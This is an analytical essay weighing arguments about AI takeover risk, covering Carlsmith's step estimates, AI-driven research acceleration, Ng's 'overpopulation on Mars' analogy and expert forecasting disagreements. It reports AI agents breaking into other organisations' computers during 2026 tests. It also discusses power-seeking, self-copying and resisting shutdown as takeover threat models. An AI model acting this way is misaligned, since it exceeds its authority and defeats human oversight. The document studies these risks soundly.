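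Narayanan quantifies the last stage in his slides. About 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The slides put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of those shares, as if AI made people 25 percent more productive while using it. He compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

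This is good evidence about how soon AI will change the economy, but it bears less directly on a takeover, because an attacker doesn't have to persuade customers. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, without any of the owners choosing to adopt it. But a patch had already been available for six months, network operators soon blocked the worm's traffic, and it gained no lasting control over anything.

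Slow adoption of AI would still make a takeover harder. A system can't seize a factory through its computers if people run the machines by hand. If companies and armies hand over more of their work to AI each year, the same system could seize more in 2040 than in 2027.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI from their account of how people and machines will divide up work because they find the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They therefore reject the condition in the chess argument without disputing what would follow from it. They don't claim to show that people could control a superintelligence, so anyone who finds the idea of one coherent can accept their figures on adoption and still be worried.

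### Feasibility as one factor in a product

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, broke the danger into six steps and gave his probability for each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He was concerned with AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems don't have to be superintelligent.

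| Step, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| Some of them seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
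| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95 percent | 5 percent |

The possibility argument bears on only part of the first step, which also covers engineering and money. Someone who became certain of the whole step and changed nothing else would raise the overall estimate from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Carlsmith based his 65 percent for this step on forecasts of AI progress, not on what physics allows. A reader who raised it to 95 percent because of the 2026 test results would get an overall estimate of 7.5 percent, though those results might well change the other figures too.

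He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He also describes ways the method can mislead. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to push the answer down. When estimating a later step, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, so the product is a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI. These are good reasons not to trust the exact figure, but the table still helps show where two people disagree.

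Much of the disagreement about takeover concerns the fifth step. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control. To go further, a system would need money, computers, secrecy, and factories or people to work for it. Large-scale construction is hard to hide, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. A system skilled at hacking would have to beat the defences of its own time, which other AI systems might help run. Carlsmith writes that we shouldn't assume such a system will have every competence that physics allows.

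He also expects smaller failures first, which people may contain and learn from, just as they cut back on nuclear power after accidents. In several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents show that agents can act outside their instructions and get past real defences, but not that the agents were seeking lasting control or could have kept it once people responded.

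The speed of AI progress affects this step more than any other. If systems improve gradually, governments and companies have years to react to each failure. If they improve very quickly, a far more capable system may fail before anyone has dealt with the previous failure. But Carlsmith's estimate doesn't depend on a sudden jump. AI Impacts treats rapid destruction and the gradual accumulation of power as separate ways people could lose control, so evidence against a rapid takeover does not weaken the case for a gradual one.

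### Whether AI can drive its own progress

Bostrom's formula and Chalmers's table of shrinking gains both depend on how much a better AI system helps to make the next one. Nobody could measure this in 2010. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a first rough estimate. It examines when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up even if AI companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

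Their calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency. If researchers double it, they can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. Each doubling uses up some of the easier ideas, and the economists estimate that the next one takes twice as much research effort to achieve at the same pace. Companies have so far supplied that effort mainly by hiring people and buying chips.

By the same estimates, doubling efficiency also raises the systems' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If that improvement alone doubled research productivity, AI would supply the extra effort itself, and any larger gain would make progress accelerate. Doubling productivity this way would take a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

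The economists compared this threshold with what has happened since early 2025. The index rose 16 points between two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would add nearly 50 percent to research effort, less than the 100 percent required.

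A pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction behaves in much the same way. It multiplies the neutrons that reach it from outside, but the reaction dies away if the source is removed. AI below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot while companies keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

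The 9 percent figure is probably too high as an average, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and engineering is only part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the rate may have changed over the 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent rate would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

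Other evidence is also mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compared Claude's research decisions with those of the company's human researchers. By the economists' account, a model from April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. The Decoder reports a less impressive result from a METR test. Contributors to an open competition had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let them spend up to 10,000 dollars, but they made only small contributions.

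*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest is quick at first and then stops. Progress can also stall because AI improves only one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and can't fall further unless the other process also gets cheaper. But a taller robot would reach more apples, and AI systems have been improving quickly.

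Even if AI research began to accelerate itself, a takeover would require more than skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, with slower progress in messier work. Hacking is largely easy to check, because an attempt either works or fails, but running a factory or keeping a group of human accomplices together is not. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at hacking some time before it could do much with what it had seized.

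Politics could also interrupt the process. The economists cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Training more capable systems may depend on such projects, so local opponents could slow a self-sustaining acceleration without intending to.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. The economists would like companies to publish how much of their research computing goes to running AI researchers, and to do randomised experiments measuring how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could randomly give some research teams the new model and others the old one, then compare their results.

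## The comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how soon AI might drive its own progress. Nobody could measure anything like that in 2015, when Andrew Ng gave the best-known reason for not worrying yet. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that hundreds of years from now people may have settled Mars and be dying of its pollution, but that it isn't productive to work on that today.

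Ng made the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, the day after Google's Go program beat one of the world's best players. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He added that he didn't object to committees studying the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

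### What Ng granted

Overpopulation on Mars breaks no law of physics, and Ng never said that dangerous AI would. In 2015 he said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't expect creativity to stay beyond computers for ever. In 2016 he admitted that robots might one day be intelligent enough for people to worry about. His case rested on three other claims:

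- **Timing:** the danger is hundreds of years away, or perhaps thousands.
- **Path:** no realistic path leads to it from the software engineers were building.
- **Usefulness:** effort spent on it now would be wasted, because nobody knows how to work on it productively.

"No law of physics forbids it" contradicts none of these claims. Ng's P(K) was already close to 1, so dividing his credence by it barely changes it. To change his mind, a proponent needs evidence about timelines, research methods or what early work can achieve.

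Refuting one of the claims does not refute the others. Engineers who design nuclear waste storage do useful work on leaks that may be thousands of years away. A danger can also be close even if no one knows what to do about it.

Ng's evidence for the path claim came from machine translation. English-to-Chinese systems had been trained on more translated text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. This was good evidence that 2015 methods were not enough, but it didn't show how long the new ideas would take to find. Rutherford's 1933 remark that atomic power was "moonshine" had the same weakness.

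### Russell's asteroid and his voyage to Mars

Russell replied in 2019 that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

The asteroid example refutes anyone who thinks a danger can be ignored just because it is far off, but it is a weaker reply to Ng's doubt about usefulness. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and arrival date, and roughly what a solution had to do, which is to push it off course. Ng didn't think anyone knew the equivalent for AI. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the 2015 interview ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), summarized his objection as not seeing a fruitful open problem.

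Russell also thought the comparison misleading because people were unlikely to try moving billions of humans to Mars, while companies and governments were already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

That is a fair correction, since Ng's version needs a long series of events that nobody had begun. But a well-funded project can still be far from success, as the alchemists were for centuries. People travelling to Mars could also postpone the trip until they had air to breathe. An AI company may not be able to postpone, because its rivals may go ahead and because it may not know in advance which system is dangerous.

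The best answer to Ng on usefulness comes elsewhere in Russell's article, where he argues that the field's standard method has a flaw researchers can study now. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, but people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. He cites social media algorithms, which learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. A far more capable machine with a badly specified objective would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve the objective once it was off. Ng couldn't see how software would turn evil, but Russell's account doesn't require it to. Researchers don't know how much the failures of weak systems can teach them about very capable ones, but Russell at least identified a problem to work on.

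### Lead time when the date is uncertain

A numerical example shows the effect of an uncertain date. Suppose Elena thinks dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of the next 400, so her average date is 200 years away. Suppose also that preparing for it takes 30 years of research.

If she knew the danger would come in exactly 200 years, the work could wait another 170. But she thinks there is a 7.5 percent chance (30 in 400) that it will arrive within 30 years, before even a project started today could finish. If the project starts in 20 years, it will finish in year 50, and the chance that the danger comes first rises to 12.5 percent. So someone who expects the danger to be two centuries away can still add five percentage points of risk by delaying the work for 20 years.

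This assumes that research done now is as good as research done later. Ng's claim about usefulness denies that. Suppose that work over the next 20 years is less effective because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like, and that it is fully effective afterwards:

| Effectiveness of work in the first 20 years | Preparation finished in | Chance that the danger comes first |
|---|---|---|
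| None, or nobody starts | year 50 | 12.5 percent |
| One tenth | year 48 | 12 percent |
| Half | year 40 | 10 percent |
| Full | year 30 | 7.5 percent |

Twenty years of early work yields half a percentage point if that work is one tenth as effective, and two and a half points if it is half as effective. In the first case, Ng could accept Russell's principle about lead time and still prefer to wait. Their dispute is then mostly about how effective early work is.

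Waiting for warning signs is a reasonable plan only if the signs come early enough, which in this example means 30 years before the danger. A commenter in the forum thread describes MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, as holding that uncertainty about dates "means we should not be confident we have all the time we need". This position doesn't require believing that the danger is close. But early work takes researchers away from other things they could be doing, and Nordmann objects on similar grounds to devoting scarce ethical attention to speculative technologies.

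### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by surveying AI researchers. He asked when they thought the field would achieve superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". In MIT Technology Review, he called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive but reported their answers as if he had asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that anyone who ignores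 dangers more than 25 years away should also ignore those of climate change.

They contrasted this with a survey that Bostrom had cited, which included a question about harm. It was sent to the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. This is better evidence that researchers were concerned than Etzioni had that they weren't, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes.

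Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's survey put people who expect superintelligence in 30 years and people who expect it in 3,000 in the same category, "more than 25 years", though they have very different reasons to prepare. They also argued that the risk comes from machines that pursue the objectives people give them more intelligently than those people can foresee, and doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and malevolent. Their closing example, Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", is less persuasive because, like Clarke's law, it relies on remembering only the cases in which the skeptics were wrong.

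In a friendly response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and said that time would tell on the rest. He did not explain why a danger 30 years away would need no preparation.

### From "hundreds of years" to "engineering problems"

Of Ng's three claims, the one about timing has aged worst. He may well have been right that human-level AI needed new ideas, but one of them, the transformer design behind today's language models, came from researchers at Google in 2017. He was right that machines learn differently from us, since language models still read far more text than any person could. Even so, they have solved mathematics problems that were beyond every AI system a year earlier.

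By September 2026 the public argument was about a timescale of years. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei called for slower development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. Even skeptics were discussing dates much earlier than "hundreds of years" away. The full title of Marcus's (2026) post *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* adds "by 2030". Someone can agree with him about 2030 and still think the danger is only decades away. No catastrophe has happened, so nobody has shown that "hundreds of years" is the wrong estimate for one, but it now looks wrong for the abilities that Ng thought were missing.

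Ng has since shifted his argument from timing to probability. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that the same statement put the odds of AI causing human extinction over a century at about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of Lindley's figure for the moon being made of green cheese. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10 to 20 percent.

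Evidence could at least raise Ng's figure. To raise it to one percent, the evidence would have to be about a hundred thousand times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that there is a "0% chance" of AI doomsday. If that is meant literally, no evidence could ever raise it.

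Carlsmith's six steps show how much confidence a probability of one in 10 million requires. Suppose Ng accepted that the dangerous kind of system will become possible and affordable, and kept Carlsmith's 80 percent for the incentive to build it and 95 percent for the final step. The three steps in between would then need probabilities of about half a percent each, while Carlsmith gave them 40, 65 and 40 percent. Extinction is narrower than a permanent loss of control, so Ng might assign a lower probability to the final step, but he would still have to be extremely confident about at least one of the steps.

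Ng has offered little to support so much confidence. Thubron's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* describes how, after the Senate forum, Ng tried to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed. One chatbot's failure to do so in 2023 is weak evidence about systems that can act for days without supervision. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he wrote that takeover scenarios rest more on science fiction than on science, and that companies use such fears to burden competitors with regulation and to attract investors. Some may well do so, but Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, has financial interests too, and nobody's motives determine how dangerous the technology is.

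His claims about path and usefulness have changed more than his tone. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that in September 2026 he acknowledged real risks, including cyber attacks, and urged the industry to work on "practical engineering problems". In October he discussed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the code-hosting company Hugging Face. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he called these engineering problems too. He said that nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly, but that engineers have made them safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and that AI is now in the middle of that process.

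The aeroplane comparison works for failures that people survive and can study, but not for the failure that proponents fear most, after which nobody could fix anything. Accepting it also means conceding much of what Ng denied in 2015. If there is "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems", as he put it in October, then people do know how to work productively on controlling AI. People still dispute how much of this work will carry over to far more capable systems, which is the subject of the first column of Elena's table.

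### Two groups of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people like Ng and people like Russell disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

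For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its estimates much. The skeptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's went from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4.

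| Question | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90 percent | 88 percent |
| AI deliberately causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02 percent | 12 percent |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally by 2100 | 0.01 percent | 3 percent |
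| People misuse AI and cause a large drop in well-being by 2100 | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics gave powerful AI a slightly higher chance than the concerned group did, so they clearly don't think it is impossible. They don't think it is centuries away either. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate for powerful AI leaves the gap between the groups as wide as before. The chance of catastrophe given such AI is then at most about 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned group.

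Some of the disagreement is about timing. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans is 405 years after the concerned group's, which sounds close to Ng's "hundreds of years". But it is also at least 350 years after the date by which they were 90 percent sure of powerful AI. The skeptics expect humans to stay in charge for centuries while living alongside machines that think better than humans do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists this gap among the things that still need explaining. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

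The groups' remaining disagreements were about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult, and how well society would respond.

The close figures for the next thousand years are for "severe harm", which includes the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being as well as extinction, so the skeptics' 30 percent doesn't mean they expect extinction eventually. It does show that many of them take very bad outcomes from AI seriously over a long enough period, and many called their own estimates worryingly high.

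The medians can't represent AI experts or forecasters in general, because each side had only eleven people, chosen because they disagreed. A later paper, *Why They Disagree* (2025), reached a similar conclusion by using software to analyse the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and only secondarily about morals.

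The forecasters also looked for events before the end of 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Without such a finding, the concerned group's median should fall from 25 to about 23 percent. On average, learning whether the finding occurs would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

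The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to demonstrations, so repeating that physics permits a catastrophe is one of the least promising ways to persuade them. The attack on Hugging Face showed some of the abilities they had in mind, but it isn't the finding the question describes, because the agents didn't establish themselves anywhere people couldn't shut them down.

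## When a mere possibility is a reason to act

The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, well below the one-percent threshold for serious credence. A proponent can reply that 0.12 percent is still alarming when everyone's life is at stake. This stakes argument holds that even a small probability is a reason to act if the loss would be large enough.

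### The stakes argument

People accept the stakes argument whenever they insure a house. Suppose a town can spend 2 million pounds on a wall that would prevent a flood costing 500 million. If p is the chance of such a flood during the life of the wall, the wall saves p × 500 million pounds on average. It is worth building if this comes to more than 2 million, so p has to be above 0.4 percent. For any precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L, the rule is:

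act if p > C / L

The threshold can be extremely low when everyone is at risk. Suppose a billion-dollar research programme would remove all risk of human extinction from AI. If we value each of eight billion lives at a million dollars, much less than American regulators do when they assess safety rules, L is 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars and the threshold is 1 in 8 million. The skeptics' median estimate for deliberate extinction, 0.02 percent, is 1,600 times the threshold, while Ng's one in 10 million is slightly below it.

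No real programme would remove the whole risk. If this one removed one percent of it, the threshold would rise to 1 in 80,000, and the skeptics' figure would still be 16 times as high. (If early work is wasted, as Ng claimed, the programme removes nothing and isn't worth any money, however high p is.)

The stakes argument therefore works for people who share the skeptics' estimate, but nobody could derive that estimate from the laws of physics. Physical possibility sets no minimum credence, so p could be one in a thousand or one in 10³⁰, and the rule gives opposite answers for those two values.

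A proponent could try to make L so large that p hardly matters, perhaps by counting everyone who might ever live. If L is 10⁴⁰ dollars, a p of one in 10³⁰ justifies spending up to 10 billion dollars. It also justifies spending that much on every other catastrophe of the same size and probability, and people can invent as many of those as they like. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020), relays an example from Michael King and his coworkers. A new chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life on Earth, but they thought it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for that reason. Hansson adds that a ban would also end the development of new medicines.

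Hansson also quotes a more modest version of the stakes argument, from a 2007 book chapter by the ethicists Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff. They wrote that if a policy had even a bare possibility of leading to a war that killed millions, we would be obliged to consider that possibility seriously, "no matter how remote". Considering one possibility takes little time, so it needs very little justification. But nobody has time to consider every remote possibility, and a reason to think about a danger may not be a reason to spend billions on it.

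### Precautions that do harm

Precautions can also cause disasters. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of one catastrophe by p but raises the chance of another, equally bad, by q. The rule then becomes:

act if p − q > C / L

When L is enormous, C / L is close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether p is larger than q. For example, a halt to AI training might prevent a takeover, but it might also let a less careful developer get ahead. Physics permits a takeover with or without a halt, so someone who knows only that can't tell whether the halt would make people safer.

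Some of the harm from delaying AI would be less dramatic. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would have prevented one percent of those deaths, a five-year delay would result in about three million more deaths.

Precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. According to Hansson, better blood tests have since made a lifelong ban unnecessary, and a short waiting period would be enough, but in 2020 many countries still had the ban, which left them with fewer donors. Genetic engineers did better. They voluntarily postponed some experiments in 1974, agreed in February 1975 that the dangers were manageable, and resumed work with safeguards. Even so, Hansson notes that activists were still describing the technology as largely unknown and potentially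 disastrous 44 years later.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Some decision theorists would object that nobody can estimate p well enough to use either rule. Estimates for rare disasters can be badly wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, cites an influential American report from 1975 that predicted one reactor meltdown for every 20,000 years of operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten meltdowns, about 13 times the predicted rate.

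Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, discusses rules for such cases. One is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. Here is how it might apply to a halt in AI training, with invented values and a weight of 0.9 on the best case:

| Option | Best case | Worst case | 0.9 × best + 0.1 × worst |
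|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Halt, if nobody can evade it | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Halt, if a secret developer could still cause a takeover | 10 | −1,000 | −91 |

Admitting that a secret developer is possible, without any estimate of how likely, changes the halt from the better choice to a much worse one. Betz credits Hansson with observing that drawing the line between possible and impossible outcomes matters as much as choosing the rule. If only the laws of physics determine that line, almost every disaster counts as a possible result of almost every option. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Betz cites, would use the worst-case rule only under certain conditions, one of which is that the outcomes are realistic, which requires more than consistency with physics.

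### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Philosophers of technology had much the same dispute in the 2000s about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Governments were paying ethicists to think ahead, and many of them wrote about immortality, mind-reading machines and an age of abundance. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to this "speculative ethics". He argues that writers start with an "if" about a technology that might one day exist and move to a "then" about consequences that need attention now, which makes an improbable future seem inevitable.

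Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. He accepts that if people could ever stop it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he says this turns into a claim that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is complicit in murder, however remote success may be. The same thing happens when "if a superintelligence had molecular nanotechnology, it could defeat us" becomes "we must prepare for a superintelligence with molecular nanotechnology". The first claim may well be true, but the second also requires some reason to think the condition is likely to be met.

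Nordmann attributes part of the problem to confusing the physically possible with the technically possible, which he defines as everything that humans can build. This is a form of feasibility in which the agent is humanity and there is no deadline. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, quotes his complaint that it is too much to ask a citizen to prepare for humans soon engineering "everything that does not contradict outright a few laws of nature".

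He also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, use this point against the defence that worrying about something irrelevant does less harm than being unprepared. They say this defence ignores what else ethicists could have done with the time. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even their personalities. The value of that neglected work is part of C in the rule above.

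Nordmann's targets included Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann read this as moving from "we can't be sure" to "the two are equally likely". That is a little unfair, since Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. But Bostrom gave no evidence about 2050 in the quoted passage, so Nordmann was right to ask for some. Nordmann also called such AI "incredible", which now looks like a worse forecast than Bostrom's.

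His standard would also have ruled out some useful work. He criticised the minutes of a workshop suggesting that paralysed people might communicate through a computer at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. The best systems then managed about five letters a minute. In 2023 two research groups reported brain implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but someone who had begun thinking about the privacy of such devices in 2007 wouldn't have wasted the time. Nordmann can fairly answer that these implants decode attempts to speak, which is far from reading thoughts.

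Nordmann accepts some kinds of concern about the future. He approves of the way people approached global warming, first checking that the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it. AI fits this pattern much better today than it did in 2007, because researchers can measure how fast the systems are improving. Someone who argues for regulation from those measurements, or from the break-ins of 2026, is doing what Nordmann recommends, while an argument from the laws of physics still starts from a mere possibility.

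### Roache and Grunwald

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them brings the best net benefit. She thought ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, and that it was a mistake to judge their topics by how speculative they are. In her view, avoiding speculation altogether would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

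Suppose an ethicist can work on a problem that is certain to arise and will harm 10,000 people, or on one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and would harm 100 million. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. If the work would prevent the same share of harm in both, Roache is right that the unlikely problem should come first.

But if the chance is one in a million, the expected harm from the second problem falls to 100 people, and the ethicist should work on the first. Roache's standard is better than a ban on speculation, but we can't apply it to a danger if all we know is that physics permits it. In that case, it gives us no reason to neglect the problems Nordmann cares about.

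Armin Grunwald, who studies the assessment of new technologies, took a middle position in 2010 and developed it in a later book chapter. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people clarify what kind of knowledge each speculative claim rests on and don't present their reflections as applied ethics, the branch that guides actual decisions. He calls the result explorative philosophy. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation because it lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may stifle speculative work.

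Grunwald's first condition is useful for claims about AI. For example, the claim that a superintelligence could build nanofactories within a year rests partly on calculations and partly on a guess about the number of tests needed. His second condition is harder to apply because it requires some way to tell when a speculation should influence actual decisions.

### Hansson's mere possibility argument

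Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, suggests a way to do this. He separates risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, and from great uncertainty, where they may not even know what the options or outcomes are. He places most future technologies in the last group. Debates about them often rely on what he calls a mere possibility argument, which has a negative form:

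- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- Therefore A should not happen.

In the positive form, B is something good and the conclusion is that A should happen. Both forms go further than the possibility argument because their conclusions are about what to do.

Hansson thinks some such arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still heed the warning. He loses almost nothing by putting the pistol down, so the decision rule's threshold is close to zero, and nobody can think of a comparable danger in doing so.

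Someone might argue for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices could have toxic effects that doctors discover only after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive than the warning about the pistol, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

He mainly worries that people can make an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in war. Since this is equally true of every option, it is no reason to prefer one over another. Such an argument should affect a decision only if the feared outcome is specific to one of the options.

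### Five steps applied to AI takeover

In 2011 Hansson combined his tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a choice that people will be able to defend afterwards.

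Suppose someone argues that governments should halt the training of more capable AI systems for five years because such a system could take control of human affairs. Here A is continued training and B is a takeover.

Searching for opposing arguments helps people avoid considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, or only those that favour their own side. An opponent of the halt could argue that more capable AI might stop an engineered pandemic, that a secret developer might carry on while everyone else stopped, or that chips might pile up during the halt and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. A supporter could argue that researchers might use the five years to learn how to control such systems.

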